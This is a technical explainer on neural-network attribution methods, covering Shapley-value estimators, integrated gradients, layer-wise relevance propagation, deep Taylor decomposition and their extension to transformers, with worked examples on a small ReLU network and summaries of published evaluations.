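The weights are largest for sets with very few or very many features. With 20 features, a set with one feature has a weight of 0.05, and a set with ten has a weight of about 0.000001. An older method, LIME, also fits a weighted linear model to altered versions of an input, but it uses rule-of-thumb weights, so it does not generally return Shapley values.

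With all 2^d sets, the regression takes at least as much computation as the original formula. Fitting it to a sample of sets, chosen with probabilities that reflect the weights, reduces the computation. As with random orders, it helps to pair each set with its complement. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* compares the sampling methods on tree models, whose exact Shapley values are known. The paired version of Kernel SHAP converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, the fastest methods sampled each feature separately and used more runs for features whose contributions varied a lot.

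### Deep SHAP and the Rescale rule

Sampling and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs. Methods that use the network's internals can be much faster. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, adapts an earlier method called DeepLIFT. It runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, then works backwards through the layers to find how much of the difference in output comes from each feature.

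For a ReLU, this uses DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which sets the multiplier to the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. One multiplies the multipliers along each route from a feature to the output, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the feature's change from the baseline.

In the small network with baseline (0, 0), the first ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, and the second's both rise from 0 to 3, so both multipliers are 1. Adding the contributions of the two routes to the output gives 1 + 1 = 2 for x1 and −1 + 1 = 0 for x2. Since x1 changes by 2 and x2 by 1, their scores are 2 × 2 = 4 and 0 × 1 = 0. The exact Shapley values are 3.5 and 0.5.

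The error comes entirely from h1:

| Part of the network | Exact Shapley values | Rescale rule |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Output | (3.5, 0.5) | (4, 0) |

When x1 is present, adding x2 lowers h1 by 1. When x1 is absent, adding x2 makes x1 − x2 negative, so ReLU still outputs 0 and h1 does not change. Averaging the two cases gives x2 an exact Shapley value of −0.5. The Rescale rule uses a multiplier of 1 in both cases because it is based only on (0, 0), where all features are absent, and (2, 1), where all are present. It therefore assigns the whole interaction of −1 to x2, whereas the earlier split into three games divides it equally between the two features.

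The general problem, as Ancona and colleagues state, is that Shapley values do not obey a chain rule, so correct values for each layer do not combine into correct values for the network. This also makes the result depend on how the network is built. For inputs that are zero or positive, the small network computes x1 + max(x1, x2). If the same function were built with a maximum unit instead of two ReLUs, Deep SHAP would return the correct (3.5, 0.5), because it has an exact formula for a maximum, which would divide max(2, 1) into 1.5 and 0.5.

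### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is the method for which one moves all the features from the baseline to the input together, along a straight line. A feature's score is the average gradient along the line, multiplied by the feature's total change:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) [b + α·(x − b)] dα,

where b is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1. In practice one averages the gradient at a limited number of points on the line. The scores satisfy completeness, apart from the error in this averaging.

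The line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). At these points, x1 − x2 = α and x1 + x2 = 3α. Both are positive when α > 0, so the gradient is (2, 0) at every point after the start. The scores are 2·2 = 4 for x1 and 1·0 = 0 for x2, the same as with the Rescale rule.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule always agree for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output. Integrated gradients uses the average slope of each ReLU along a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the first hidden layer, this slope is the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input, which is the Rescale multiplier. The two methods can differ in deeper networks because the inputs to later layers need not change at a steady rate along the line.

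Ordinary Shapley values average the credits from two other paths between the same points, one through (2, 0) and one through (0, 1). Integrated gradients follows the diagonal, which does not cross the kink that affects the credits on the path through (0, 1).

Shapley values approach integrated gradients as the features are cut into smaller pieces. Suppose that x1 and x2 are each split in half and the four halves are added in random order. Of the six possible sequences, three give x2 a total credit of 0, two give it 0.5 and one gives it 1. The average is 1/3, down from 1/2 when the features were whole. As the pieces get smaller, both features grow at nearly the same rate, the path stays close to the diagonal, and the credit for x2 approaches 0. The limit is the Aumann-Shapley value, which economists use to share costs among infinitely many tiny players. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of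 the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes integrated gradients as an import of this method into machine learning.

So (4, 0) is a poor estimate of the Shapley values but the exact Aumann-Shapley answer. The choice between the two depends partly on whether a half-present feature makes sense. It does for a pixel, which can be half as bright, but a yes-or-no column in a table has no natural halfway point.

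### How large are the errors in practice?

Ancona and colleagues compared several methods with exact Shapley values on a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. To compute the exact values, they ran the network on all 262,144 subsets of the features for each of 100 test samples. They also tested a network for DNA sequences and one for handwritten digits, where they used long sampling runs to approximate the exact values. On all three networks, their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), estimated both the size of the scores and the ranking of features more accurately than integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the removal of one feature at a time.

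DASP considers random sets of features of a fixed size. It treats the inputs to the first layer's neurons as normally distributed and calculates how the mean and variance change from layer to layer, which avoids running the network on each set. The difference between the results with and without a feature estimates that feature's average contribution at that size. The full calculation takes on the order of d² passes for d features, or fewer if only some sizes are tested. Sampling eventually became more accurate than DASP, but needed many more evaluations. DASP has a bias that extra computation cannot remove, because the values inside a network are neither exactly normal nor independent.

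Ancona and colleagues also found that Kernel SHAP did worse than simple sampling on the digits, so its good results on tree models may not carry over to every network. Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to test newer estimators on neural networks. LeverageSHAP, a recent variant of the regression approach, had lower errors than Kernel SHAP. Another, TreeMSR, did well on some datasets and badly on others.

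A single run of an estimator doesn't show how far off its estimate is. Boetius and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP 100 times on a network trained to classify mushrooms to measure how much its estimates varied. This took 346 seconds at the largest sample size that fitted in memory, compared with 25 seconds for their exact calculation. On a network trained on credit defaults, the repeated runs took 123 seconds and the exact calculation took 133. So for a network with around 20 features, it can be worth trying an exact method before spending much effort on checking an approximate one.

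### Long texts and language models

A prompt for a language model may have hundreds or thousands of words, and each run of a large model takes a lot of computation. When the model writes an answer, there is also no single output number to divide among the words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a common solution, which is to keep the original answer fixed, mask parts of the prompt, and measure how probable the answer still is under the model. What replaces a missing word can change the ranking, as Lu found for BERT.

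Grouping words can reduce the computation needed. Kang and colleagues cite methods that first score paragraphs, then divide the text further into sentences and words. In their experiments on questions about Wikipedia articles, they treat each sentence as one feature. But a group's score is not generally the sum of its members' scores. If the output is 1 when all three words are present and 0 otherwise, each word gets 1/3. If two of the words form a group, the group and the remaining word get 1/2 each.

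The other approach assumes that only a few combinations of words matter. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", ordinary scores give "never" and "fails" positive credit separately, although it is the pair that makes the sentence positive. SPEX looks for such combinations by writing the value function as a Fourier sum, with one term for every set of features. For the small network with baseline (0, 0), the sum is

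v = 2.25 + 1.75·s1 + 0.25·s2 − 0.25·s1·s2,

where s1 is +1 if x1 is present and −1 if it is absent, and likewise for s2. The Shapley values are twice the single-feature coefficients, 3.5 and 0.5. The last term adds nothing to them because it is the same when both features are present as when both are absent. In larger sums, terms with three features, five features and so on also contribute, and their features share the credit equally.

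A prompt with 100 words has 2^100 terms, one for each combination of words, but if nearly all of them are close to zero, SPEX only has to find the large ones. It chooses which words to mask in each run with an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX uses it to recover the list of important word combinations. For 100 features, it needs about 20,000 runs to find combinations of up to five words, and it works for up to about 1,000 features.

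Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs roughly tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a combination of words has a large coefficient, the smaller combinations inside it usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX masks random parts of the prompt, records the language model's outputs, and trains an ensemble of trees to predict them. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks. A formula converts these coefficients into Shapley values for this simplified copy of the language model, so their accuracy depends on how closely the copy fits the original.

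Both papers test the fit by masking random parts of the text and predicting the output. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per feature. Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP scores can do worse on this test than always guessing the average output. Even exact Shapley values can fail it. For example, if the output is 1 when all ten words of a sentence are present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of 0.1. Adding the values of any five words then predicts 0.5, but the true output is 0. The fitted copy, which includes combinations of features, is therefore a better guide to what the model would do with half the prompt missing than the Shapley values calculated from it.

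## How does layer-wise relevance propagation work, and where does Taylor expansion come in?

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs only the input being explained, whereas the methods for Shapley values compare the network's output on that input with its output on something else, such as a baseline or a partly masked copy. The network first runs forward once, and the software stores every neuron's activation. A second pass then works back from the output to the input features, dividing the output into shares layer by layer.

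Bach and colleagues define the method by how it must divide relevance among neurons. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the output. The procedure divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and the portions must add up to the relevance being divided. A neuron that feeds into several others gets a portion from each, and its relevance is the sum of these portions. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the features' scores add up to the output.

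This leaves the size of the portions open. One could divide a neuron's relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. Every input would then get a score with the same sign as the output, which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many classification problems, where some pixels count against the answer. They define layer-wise relevance propagation as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so two people can apply it to the same prediction and get different scores.

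### The basic rule

The simplest rule that keeps the signs divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input added to its sum. Let z(ij) = x(i)·w(ij) be the contribution of input i to neuron j, and let z(j) be the sum of all the contributions plus the bias. The portion for input i is

R(i ← j) = z(ij) / z(j) × R(j).

In the small network at (2, 1), the output of 4 is the sum of h1 = 1 and h2 = 3, so these neurons have relevances of 1 and 3. The inputs x1 and x2 contribute 2 and −1 to h1, which add up to its relevance of 1, so their portions are 2 and −1. They contribute 2 and 1 to h2, which add up to its relevance of 3, so their portions are 2 and 1. In total, x1 gets 4 and x2 gets 0. The 0 is the sum of −1 and +1, so it doesn't show that x2 lowered h1 and raised h2.

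The rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs using only their contributions to the neuron's sum. The ReLU does not appear in the formula, so the rule also works for activation functions that have no derivative.

A bias receives a share of the relevance like any other contribution. If h2 had a bias of 1, its sum would rise from 3 to 4, and the features would get only three quarters of its relevance. The feature scores would then add up to less than the output, unless we also divided the bias's share among the features.

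### Epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma

The basic rule produces extreme values when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and contributions of 5 and −4.99. Their sum is 0.01, so the portions are 500 and −499. These still add up to 1, but they would dominate the heatmap, which colours each pixel by its score.

Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The first, the epsilon rule, adds a small number ε to the denominator, or subtracts it if the sum is negative, to keep the denominator from getting too close to zero. With ε = 0.1, the portions in the example shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4. They now add up to only 0.09, because ε absorbs relevance just as a bias does. A neuron with a large sum loses very little relevance.

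The alpha-beta rule keeps positive and negative contributions apart:

R(i ← j) = [α × z(ij)⁺ / (sum of positive contributions) − β × z(ij)⁻ / (sum of negative contributions)] × R(j),

where z(ij)⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, z(ij)⁻ is the same for negative contributions, and α − β = 1. (Bach and colleagues write a plus sign in the middle and require α + β = 1, which comes to the same thing.) With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron above gives portions of 2 and −1, however closely its contributions cancel. The two parts only balance if the neuron has contributions of both signs. In the small network h2 has no negative ones, so α = 2 would turn its relevance of 3 into 6, and an implementation has to treat such neurons separately to preserve the total.

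The gamma rule, from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019), multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before applying the basic rule. With γ = 0 it is the same as the basic rule, and as γ grows, negative contributions matter less. The rule is meant to reduce noise. In networks with many layers, gradients can change erratically between similar inputs, and so can explanations from the basic and epsilon rules. The simple form of the gamma rule suits neurons with positive sums and inputs that are never negative. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that boosts the negative contributions instead when a neuron's sum is negative.

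| Rule | Scores for the small network | Total | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (4, 0) | 4 | Following each contribution exactly |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (2.5, 0.25) | 2.75 | Avoiding division by almost zero |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | (3, 1) | 4 | Setting the weight of positive and negative evidence |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (3.33, 0.67) | 4 | Reducing noise while keeping some negative evidence |

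People often combine rules in one network. To explain classifiers of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule for the last layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below it, whose neurons each take input from a small patch. Such combinations may work well, but the requirement to preserve the total does not determine which rules to use. Taylor expansion was an attempt to give the rules a firmer basis.

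### Why not expand the whole network at once?

A first-order Taylor expansion around a root point also divides an output among the features. In principle, one could apply it to the whole network at once instead of layer by layer.

A good root is hard to find. It should be close to the input, and finding it in a general network requires an iterative search that runs and differentiates the network at every step. Montavon and colleagues note that this is slow and can fail because the search gets stuck. Even if the search succeeds, Bach and colleagues point out that the nearest root of an image classifier may look identical to the original photograph, since tiny changes to many pixels can be enough to change the classifier's answer. We then learn little about the object from the difference between the two images. One could instead search along the line from the image to its closest neighbour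 in another class, but natural images vary so much that most points on this line don't look like real photographs.

A first-order Taylor expansion also leaves a remainder, so its scores can fail to add up to the output. In the small network, the nearest root to (2, 1) is (0, 0), where four linear regions meet, with gradients (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). Multiplying each gradient elementwise by the step from the root to the input, (2, 1), gives scores of (4, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (0, 0). Only the first pair adds up to the output, 4. In a large network, a single first-order expansion can leave out much of the output.

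### One expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues posted in 2015 and published in 2017, replaces this one hard expansion with many easy ones. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below and expands each function around its own root.

In the small network, the first function is the output, h1 + h2. At a root, h1 + h2 = 0, and since a ReLU never outputs a negative number, the only possible root is h1 = h2 = 0. Both slopes are 1, so the relevances are 1 and 3, the same as the activations.

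The next function is h1's relevance, ReLU(x1 − x2). It is zero wherever x1 is no larger than x2, so its roots are easy to find. The function is linear between the input and the first root reached from it, so expanding at that root leaves no remainder, provided the slope is taken on the active side of the kink. Montavon and colleagues also require every bias to be zero or negative, which guarantees that setting all the inputs to zero gives a root.

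Each neuron has many roots, and the choice among them determines the rule. Suppose one moves away from the input along some direction v until the neuron's sum reaches zero. Working out the Taylor terms at that point gives

R(i ← j) = v(i)·w(ij) / [sum over all inputs k of v(k)·w(kj)] × R(j).

The length of the step cancels out, so only the direction matters. Montavon and colleagues derive four rules from it:

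- **w² rule:** if the inputs can take any value, the nearest root lies in the direction of the weights, so v(i) = w(ij). Each input's share is proportional to its squared weight.
- **z rule:** moving all the inputs towards zero means v(i) = x(i), which gives the basic rule.
- **z⁺ rule:** if the inputs cannot be negative, one can move only those with positive weights towards zero and leave the others alone. This gives shares in proportion to the positive contributions, as in the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.
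- **z^B rule:** if each input has a lowest value l and a highest value h, as pixels do, one can move the inputs with positive weights towards l and those with negative weights towards h. The share is proportional to x·w − l·w⁺ − h·w⁻, where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight.

For the small network, and a range of 0 to 3 in the last row, the roots and scores are:

| Rule | Root for h1 | Root for h2 | Scores |
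|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (2, 2) |
| z (basic) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| z⁺ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| z^B | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) |

Under the z⁺ rule, h1 has a positive weight for x1 and a negative weight for x2, so only x1 moves. It moves by 1, which puts the root point at (1, 1), and x1 receives all of h1's relevance of 1. For h2, both weights are positive, so both inputs move to zero, and x1 receives 2 and x2 receives 1. Across h1 and h2, x1 receives a total of 3 and x2 a total of 1.

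Every pair of scores in the table adds up to 4, but x2's share ranges from zero to half. The theory narrows the choice of rule according to which inputs are possible. The w² rule's root for h2 has x2 = −0.5, which is impossible if x2 is the activation of a ReLU in the layer below, so Montavon and colleagues use the z⁺ rule there. The w² rule also gives each feature a score of 2 at the input (2, 0), even though x2 is zero, because the weights are the same size and the rule doesn't use x2's value. This is reasonable if zero is an ordinary value, but not if it means the feature is absent.

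Montavon and colleagues also want scores that are never negative, and they call a heatmap consistent if it has both this property and completeness. The w² and z^B rules guarantee consistency for a one-layer network of the kind they study, and the z⁺ rule does so when the inputs are never negative. The basic rule does not, since x2's portion from h1 is −1. One advantage of consistency is that if the network detects no trace of an object and outputs 0, the whole heatmap must be blank, because there are no negative scores to cancel positive ones. But requiring non-negative scores also assumes that nothing in the image is evidence against the answer, as Montavon and colleagues acknowledge. Bach and colleagues treat such counter-evidence as useful. For instance, a bar at the top of a handwritten 1 would be evidence against a 1 and for a 7.

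### The assumption that carries the rules to deep networks

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron's relevance is simply its activation, which is a known function of the inputs. Deeper down, a neuron's relevance also depends on all the layers above it. Under the z⁺ rule, the relevance of neuron k is

R(k) = x(k) × [sum over the neurons l above of w(kl)⁺·R(l) / (sum over k′ of x(k′)·w(k′l)⁺)].

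Montavon and colleagues assume that the factor in square brackets is a positive constant, because it pools information from many neurons and depends only weakly on any one of them. The relevance is then a constant times a ReLU, which has the same roots as the ReLU itself, so every rule above still applies. Some of the networks they study also pool groups of neurons by summing them or taking the largest, which adds a second factor that they treat the same way.

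With few neurons the approximation is rough. Suppose the small network's last step were instead ReLU(2·h2 − h1), which gives 5 at (2, 1). The z⁺ rule assigns all 5 to h2, which is h2's activation of 3 times a factor of 1.67. If h2 fell to 2 while h1 stayed at 1, the output would be 3 and the factor 1.5. At h2 = 0.5, the output and the factor would both be 0, even though h2 is still above zero. One of the main disputes about the method's foundations is whether the factor is steady enough in real networks.

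Montavon and colleagues also propose an alternative, the min-max relevance model, which trains an extra one-layer network to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below and the relevances above, then applies the Taylor rules to that network. This avoids the assumption about constants, but the scores add up only as well as the extra network fits, and the method would take a lot of computation for a large model. The version without training uses the z⁺ rule in every layer except the first, where it uses the w² or z^B rule because pixels are not ReLU activations.

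### The two-digit experiment

To test the rules, Montavon and colleagues placed two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset side by side in an image of 28 by 56 pixels. One digit was a distractor between 4 and 9. The network had to output 100 if the other digit was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The network had 400 hidden neurons, and the training procedure kept all biases at or below zero, as the theory requires.

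They compared four kinds of heatmap: squared gradients (sensitivity analysis), a single Taylor expansion of the whole network around a nearby root, and deep Taylor decomposition with the w² and z^B rules. To check completeness, they plotted the sum of the pixel scores against the network's output for many images. If a method is complete, every point lies on the diagonal. To check positivity, they made a histogram of all the pixel scores and looked for negative ones.

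Both deep Taylor rules passed both tests. The single expansion gave mostly positive scores but lost a large part of the output, even though its root only had to bring the output below a tenth of its original value. Squared gradients are always positive, but they need not add up to the output, and they gave considerable weight to the empty border of the image. All four methods put most of the relevance on the right digit. The w² and z^B heatmaps were both blurry, but the z^B heatmaps covered the digit fully, while the w² heatmaps were slightly out of line with the strokes.

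The rules provably guarantee completeness and positivity in this network, so the plots mainly confirm that the software implements the rules correctly. A heatmap that gave each of the 1,568 pixels an equal share of the output would also have both properties. The experiment is more informative about the single Taylor expansion, since it shows how much of the output the heatmap can omit even in a network with one hidden layer.

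They then repeated the test with two layers of 400 neurons. The single expansion lost relevance again, and its heatmaps became noisy. The trained relevance model almost preserved the total relevance, and the version without training preserved it exactly. These two produced heatmaps of similar quality, which supports using the one that needs no training.

Montavon and colleagues also applied the version that needs less computation to two large photograph classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, without retraining them. They skipped the normalisation layers and treated positive biases as extra neurons. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and the wheels of a motorbike, but for sheep against a background of the same colour, the method assigned much of the relevance to the background.

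The comparison with Bach and colleagues' original rules was more mixed. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogleNet and produced much negative relevance on the digits. Deep Taylor decomposition needed no tuning, but the original rules gave sharper heatmaps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues could not yet explain why.

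### Extending the rules to transformers

These rules all apply to neurons that add up separate contributions from their inputs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain steps that don't work this way. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, and its attention layers update each token with information from the others. For every pair of tokens, the layer computes a score from two lists called the query and the key. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each weight by another list, the value, and adds up the products.

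For example, suppose a token has attention scores of 1.1 and 0 for two other tokens. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If those tokens' values are the single numbers 2 and 4, the output is 0.75·2 + 0.25·4 = 2.5. Suppose the output's relevance is also 2.5.

The basic rule divides this relevance into 1.5 for the first product and 1 for the second. But each product has two factors, the weight and the value, and both depend on the input. Applying the rule first to the weights and then to the values gives each set the full 2.5, which doubles the total.

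*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation layers as the main causes of unreliable explanations and proposes a more stable way to propagate relevance through them. At the attention step, it treats the weights as constants. The values then get all the relevance, 1.5 and 1, and none passes through softmax. Achtibat and colleagues call this variant CP-LRP. It preserves the total relevance, but it can't show why the layer gave more weight to one token than another, because the queries and keys get no relevance.

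AttnLRP, their own method, gives half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the value. In the example, the weights get 0.75 and 0.5, and so do the values. This follows from Shapley's formula with a baseline of zero, which divides a product equally between its factors. In general, the relevance of the attention weight A(ji) is

R(A(ji)) = sum over p of A(ji)·V(ip)·R(O(jp)) / (2·O(jp) + ε),

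where V holds the values, O holds the outputs, and p runs over the entries in each token's list.

The weights' relevance then has to pass through softmax. Here AttnLRP uses a Taylor expansion around the actual input:

R(x(i)) = x(i) × [R(s(i)) − s(i) × (sum over j of R(s(j)))],

where x(i) is a score and s(i) is the weight that softmax makes from it. In the example, the first score gets 1.1 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 1.25), or about −0.21, and the second gets 0. The negative sign makes sense. Raising the first score would shift weight towards the smaller value, 2, and lower the output.

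But the weights had a relevance of 1.25, and only −0.21 reaches the scores. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias term, because softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. They count this relevance as preserved, but it never reaches the tokens, so the tokens' relevance need not add up to the output.

Forcing the relevances to add up was worse. Some earlier methods did this by passing relevance through softmax unchanged or spreading the bias's share equally over the scores. A score of exactly zero could then receive relevance, and the next step would divide by zero. In one example, a question about Mount Everest, these methods produced relevances of about 10^15, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

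Normalisation layers rescale a token's list of numbers, for instance by dividing it by its standard deviation. Doubling the list leaves the result almost unchanged, so a Taylor expansion around the actual input has almost no slope in that direction, and the bias term absorbs over 99% of the relevance. *XAI for Transformers* treats the divisor as a constant, so relevance passes through the rescaling unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues keep this solution and show that it also follows from an expansion around zero. Relevance also passes unchanged through activation functions, since each has one input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers left out the blocks that contain these functions and applied the rules only within attention.

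Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP by replacing tokens in order of their scores. They did this once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the gap between the two effects on the model's prediction. For LLaMA 2 predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP and 0.18 for gradient × input. On questions answered by Mixtral, a model with extra softmax steps that choose which parts of the network to use, AttnLRP's top-scoring token was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP.

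For an image transformer, however, the gap was 6.19 for AttnLRP and 6.06 for CP-LRP, both with the gamma rule. Without it, the gap for CP-LRP was only 2.53, so for images the choice between the gamma and epsilon rules mattered far more than the treatment of softmax. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping softmax in image transformers when speed is a priority.

The backward pass also assigns a relevance score to every neuron it passes through. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP gave a high score to a neuron that responds to text about cold weather. When Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and amplified another associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the new answer.

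A transformer also receives information about each token's position in the text, and *Revisiting LRP* criticises existing methods for ignoring it. These methods lose any relevance that belongs to a token's position, which is another reason the token scores may not add up to the model's output.

### One modified gradient times the input

Despite the number of rules, the whole procedure can run as a single gradient calculation with a few changes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the scores as

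R = x × (modified gradient of the output with respect to x),

and uses them to score the inputs of forecasting models. To see why this works, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some number, R(j) = x(j)·g(j). The basic rule then becomes

R(i) = x(i) × [sum over j of w(ij) · (x(j)/z(j)) · g(j)].

The part in square brackets is the usual formula for passing a gradient back through a layer, except that the ratio x(j)/z(j) replaces the slope of the activation function. Both equal 1 for an active ReLU. For SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many language models use, the ratio at z = 1 is 0.73 and the slope is 0.93.

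The transformer rules fit the same pattern. The rule for a product of attention weights and values halves the ordinary slopes, and the rule for a normalisation layer treats the divisor as a constant. Softmax keeps its ordinary slopes because AttnLRP expands it around the actual input. In the small network at (2, 1), no slopes change, so the modified gradient is the ordinary one, (2, 0), and multiplying it by the input gives the basic rule's (4, 0).

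Because of this, relevance propagation takes about as much computation as a gradient, and one can differentiate the scores themselves. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, do this with models that answer questions about images or sound. Before the model produces each token, they adjust its keys and values in seven small steps that shift relevance from the text to the image or recording, with a penalty for departing from the model's original predictions. For the model LLaVA-1.5, the share of sentences that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%. The share of objects in the picture that the descriptions mentioned also fell slightly, from 75.2% to 72%.

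### Rules for operations instead of layers

Someone still has to implement the rules for each model. The AttnLRP software uses a modified copy of every architecture it supports, and a new kind of layer needs a new rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids this by defining rules for elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum. Deep learning software already records these operations to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same record backwards.

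The record lacks some of the numbers that relevance propagation needs. The slopes of a sum a + b are always 1, so the software does not store a and b, but dividing the sum's relevance between them requires their values. DynamicLRP postpones the division using a placeholder called a promise, continues back through the record until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the postponed steps. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the running time grows with network size in the same way as for an ordinary backward pass.

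DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models for text, images and sound without model-specific code. Of the 25 missing steps, 24 were in Mamba, a language model without attention. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP in a test that hides patches of the image. It produced 9.7 explanations per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used more memory. On VGG-16, it scored slightly higher than Zennit, a standard program for relevance propagation, but ran more slowly. The models in these tests had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models.

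Even when LRP covers every operation, researchers still have to choose a rule for each one. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance by absolute size, so 5 + (−4) with a relevance of 1 gives 0.56 and 0.44, where the basic rule gives 5 and −4. This is stable, but Bach and colleagues considered this kind of division unrealistic because it hides opposing evidence. In the image transformer test, Lee and Millan Arias skipped softmax, as CP-LRP does, and used the gamma rule with γ = 130 for the convolutional layer, which is close to the z⁺ rule, and γ = 0.001 for the linear layers, which is almost the basic rule.

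## Is relevance propagation well founded, and do its heatmaps reflect the network?

Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf argued in 2022 that deep Taylor decomposition doesn't give relevance propagation a mathematical basis, though many papers cite it as one. In 2020, they and Maximilian Granz had reported that, for several popular rules, the heatmap hardly depends on the network's last layers, which produce the classifier's answer. These criticisms need separate evidence, because a rule with a poor derivation can still produce useful heatmaps.

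### Do the root points stay where the expansion is valid?

An input's linear region is the set of inputs reachable from it without switching any ReLU on or off, and the gradient is the same throughout. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact if the root point is in this region, or on its edge with the gradient taken from the inside. Beyond the edge, the network follows a different linear function, whose gradient may have little to do with the output at the original input.

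Sixt and Landgraf prove that using one expansion per neuron does not relax this condition. At every layer, a valid root point still has to lie in the linear region of all the layers above. The rules include no check for this, because they compute the shares directly without searching for a root.

The altered version of the small network, whose last step is ReLU(2·h2 − h1), shows how a root can end up in the wrong place. At (2, 1) its output is 5 and its gradient is (1, 3). The w² rule's root for h2 is (0.5, −0.5). Between these two points, h1 stays at 1 while h2 falls from 3 to 0. The output reaches zero when h2 is 0.5, so at the root the last ReLU is off and the network's gradient is (0, 0).

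Sixt and Landgraf also reject the claim that zero or negative biases make the origin a valid root. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3. At x = 0, both the output and the slope are 0, so an expansion there explains none of that 2. Using the slope from the active side instead gives 3, which is too much. With that slope, expanding at x = 1, the edge of the active region, gives the correct value of 2.

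To see how often the rules fail, they built a three-layer network with ten inputs, ten neurons per layer, random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with outputs above 0.1 and calculated the root points that each rule implies. They compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. Two points in the same region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can have equal gradients too, so the test can miss roots that lie outside the input's region.

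For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires 100%. The basic, w² and z⁺ rules also fell short. For the gamma rule, 13.85% of the root points gave exactly the same network output as the input, so moving from the input to one of them can hardly explain that output.

The network was tiny and untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence about real classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf needed only one network, because they wanted a counterexample. They expect larger networks to do worse, since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

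### Fixed and moving root points

Suppose first that the root points stay where they are when the input moves slightly. Sixt and Landgraf prove that, with one root point per layer, the whole chain of expansions then reduces to

R(x) = R(root) + (gradient at x) × (x − root),

where the multiplication is feature by feature. If the root is zero and has no relevance, this is gradient × input, an awkward result for a theory whose aim was partly to find something more stable than the gradient.

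If the root points instead move with the input, the theory constrains the explanations too little. The relevance of a neuron with activation h and root r depends on the distance h − r, and passing relevance down a layer involves differentiating that distance. Its derivative with respect to h is 1 if r is fixed, 0.1 if r rises by 0.9 for each unit of h, and −2 if r rises by 3. The theory places no limit on how fast a root may move, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots could justify any explanation.

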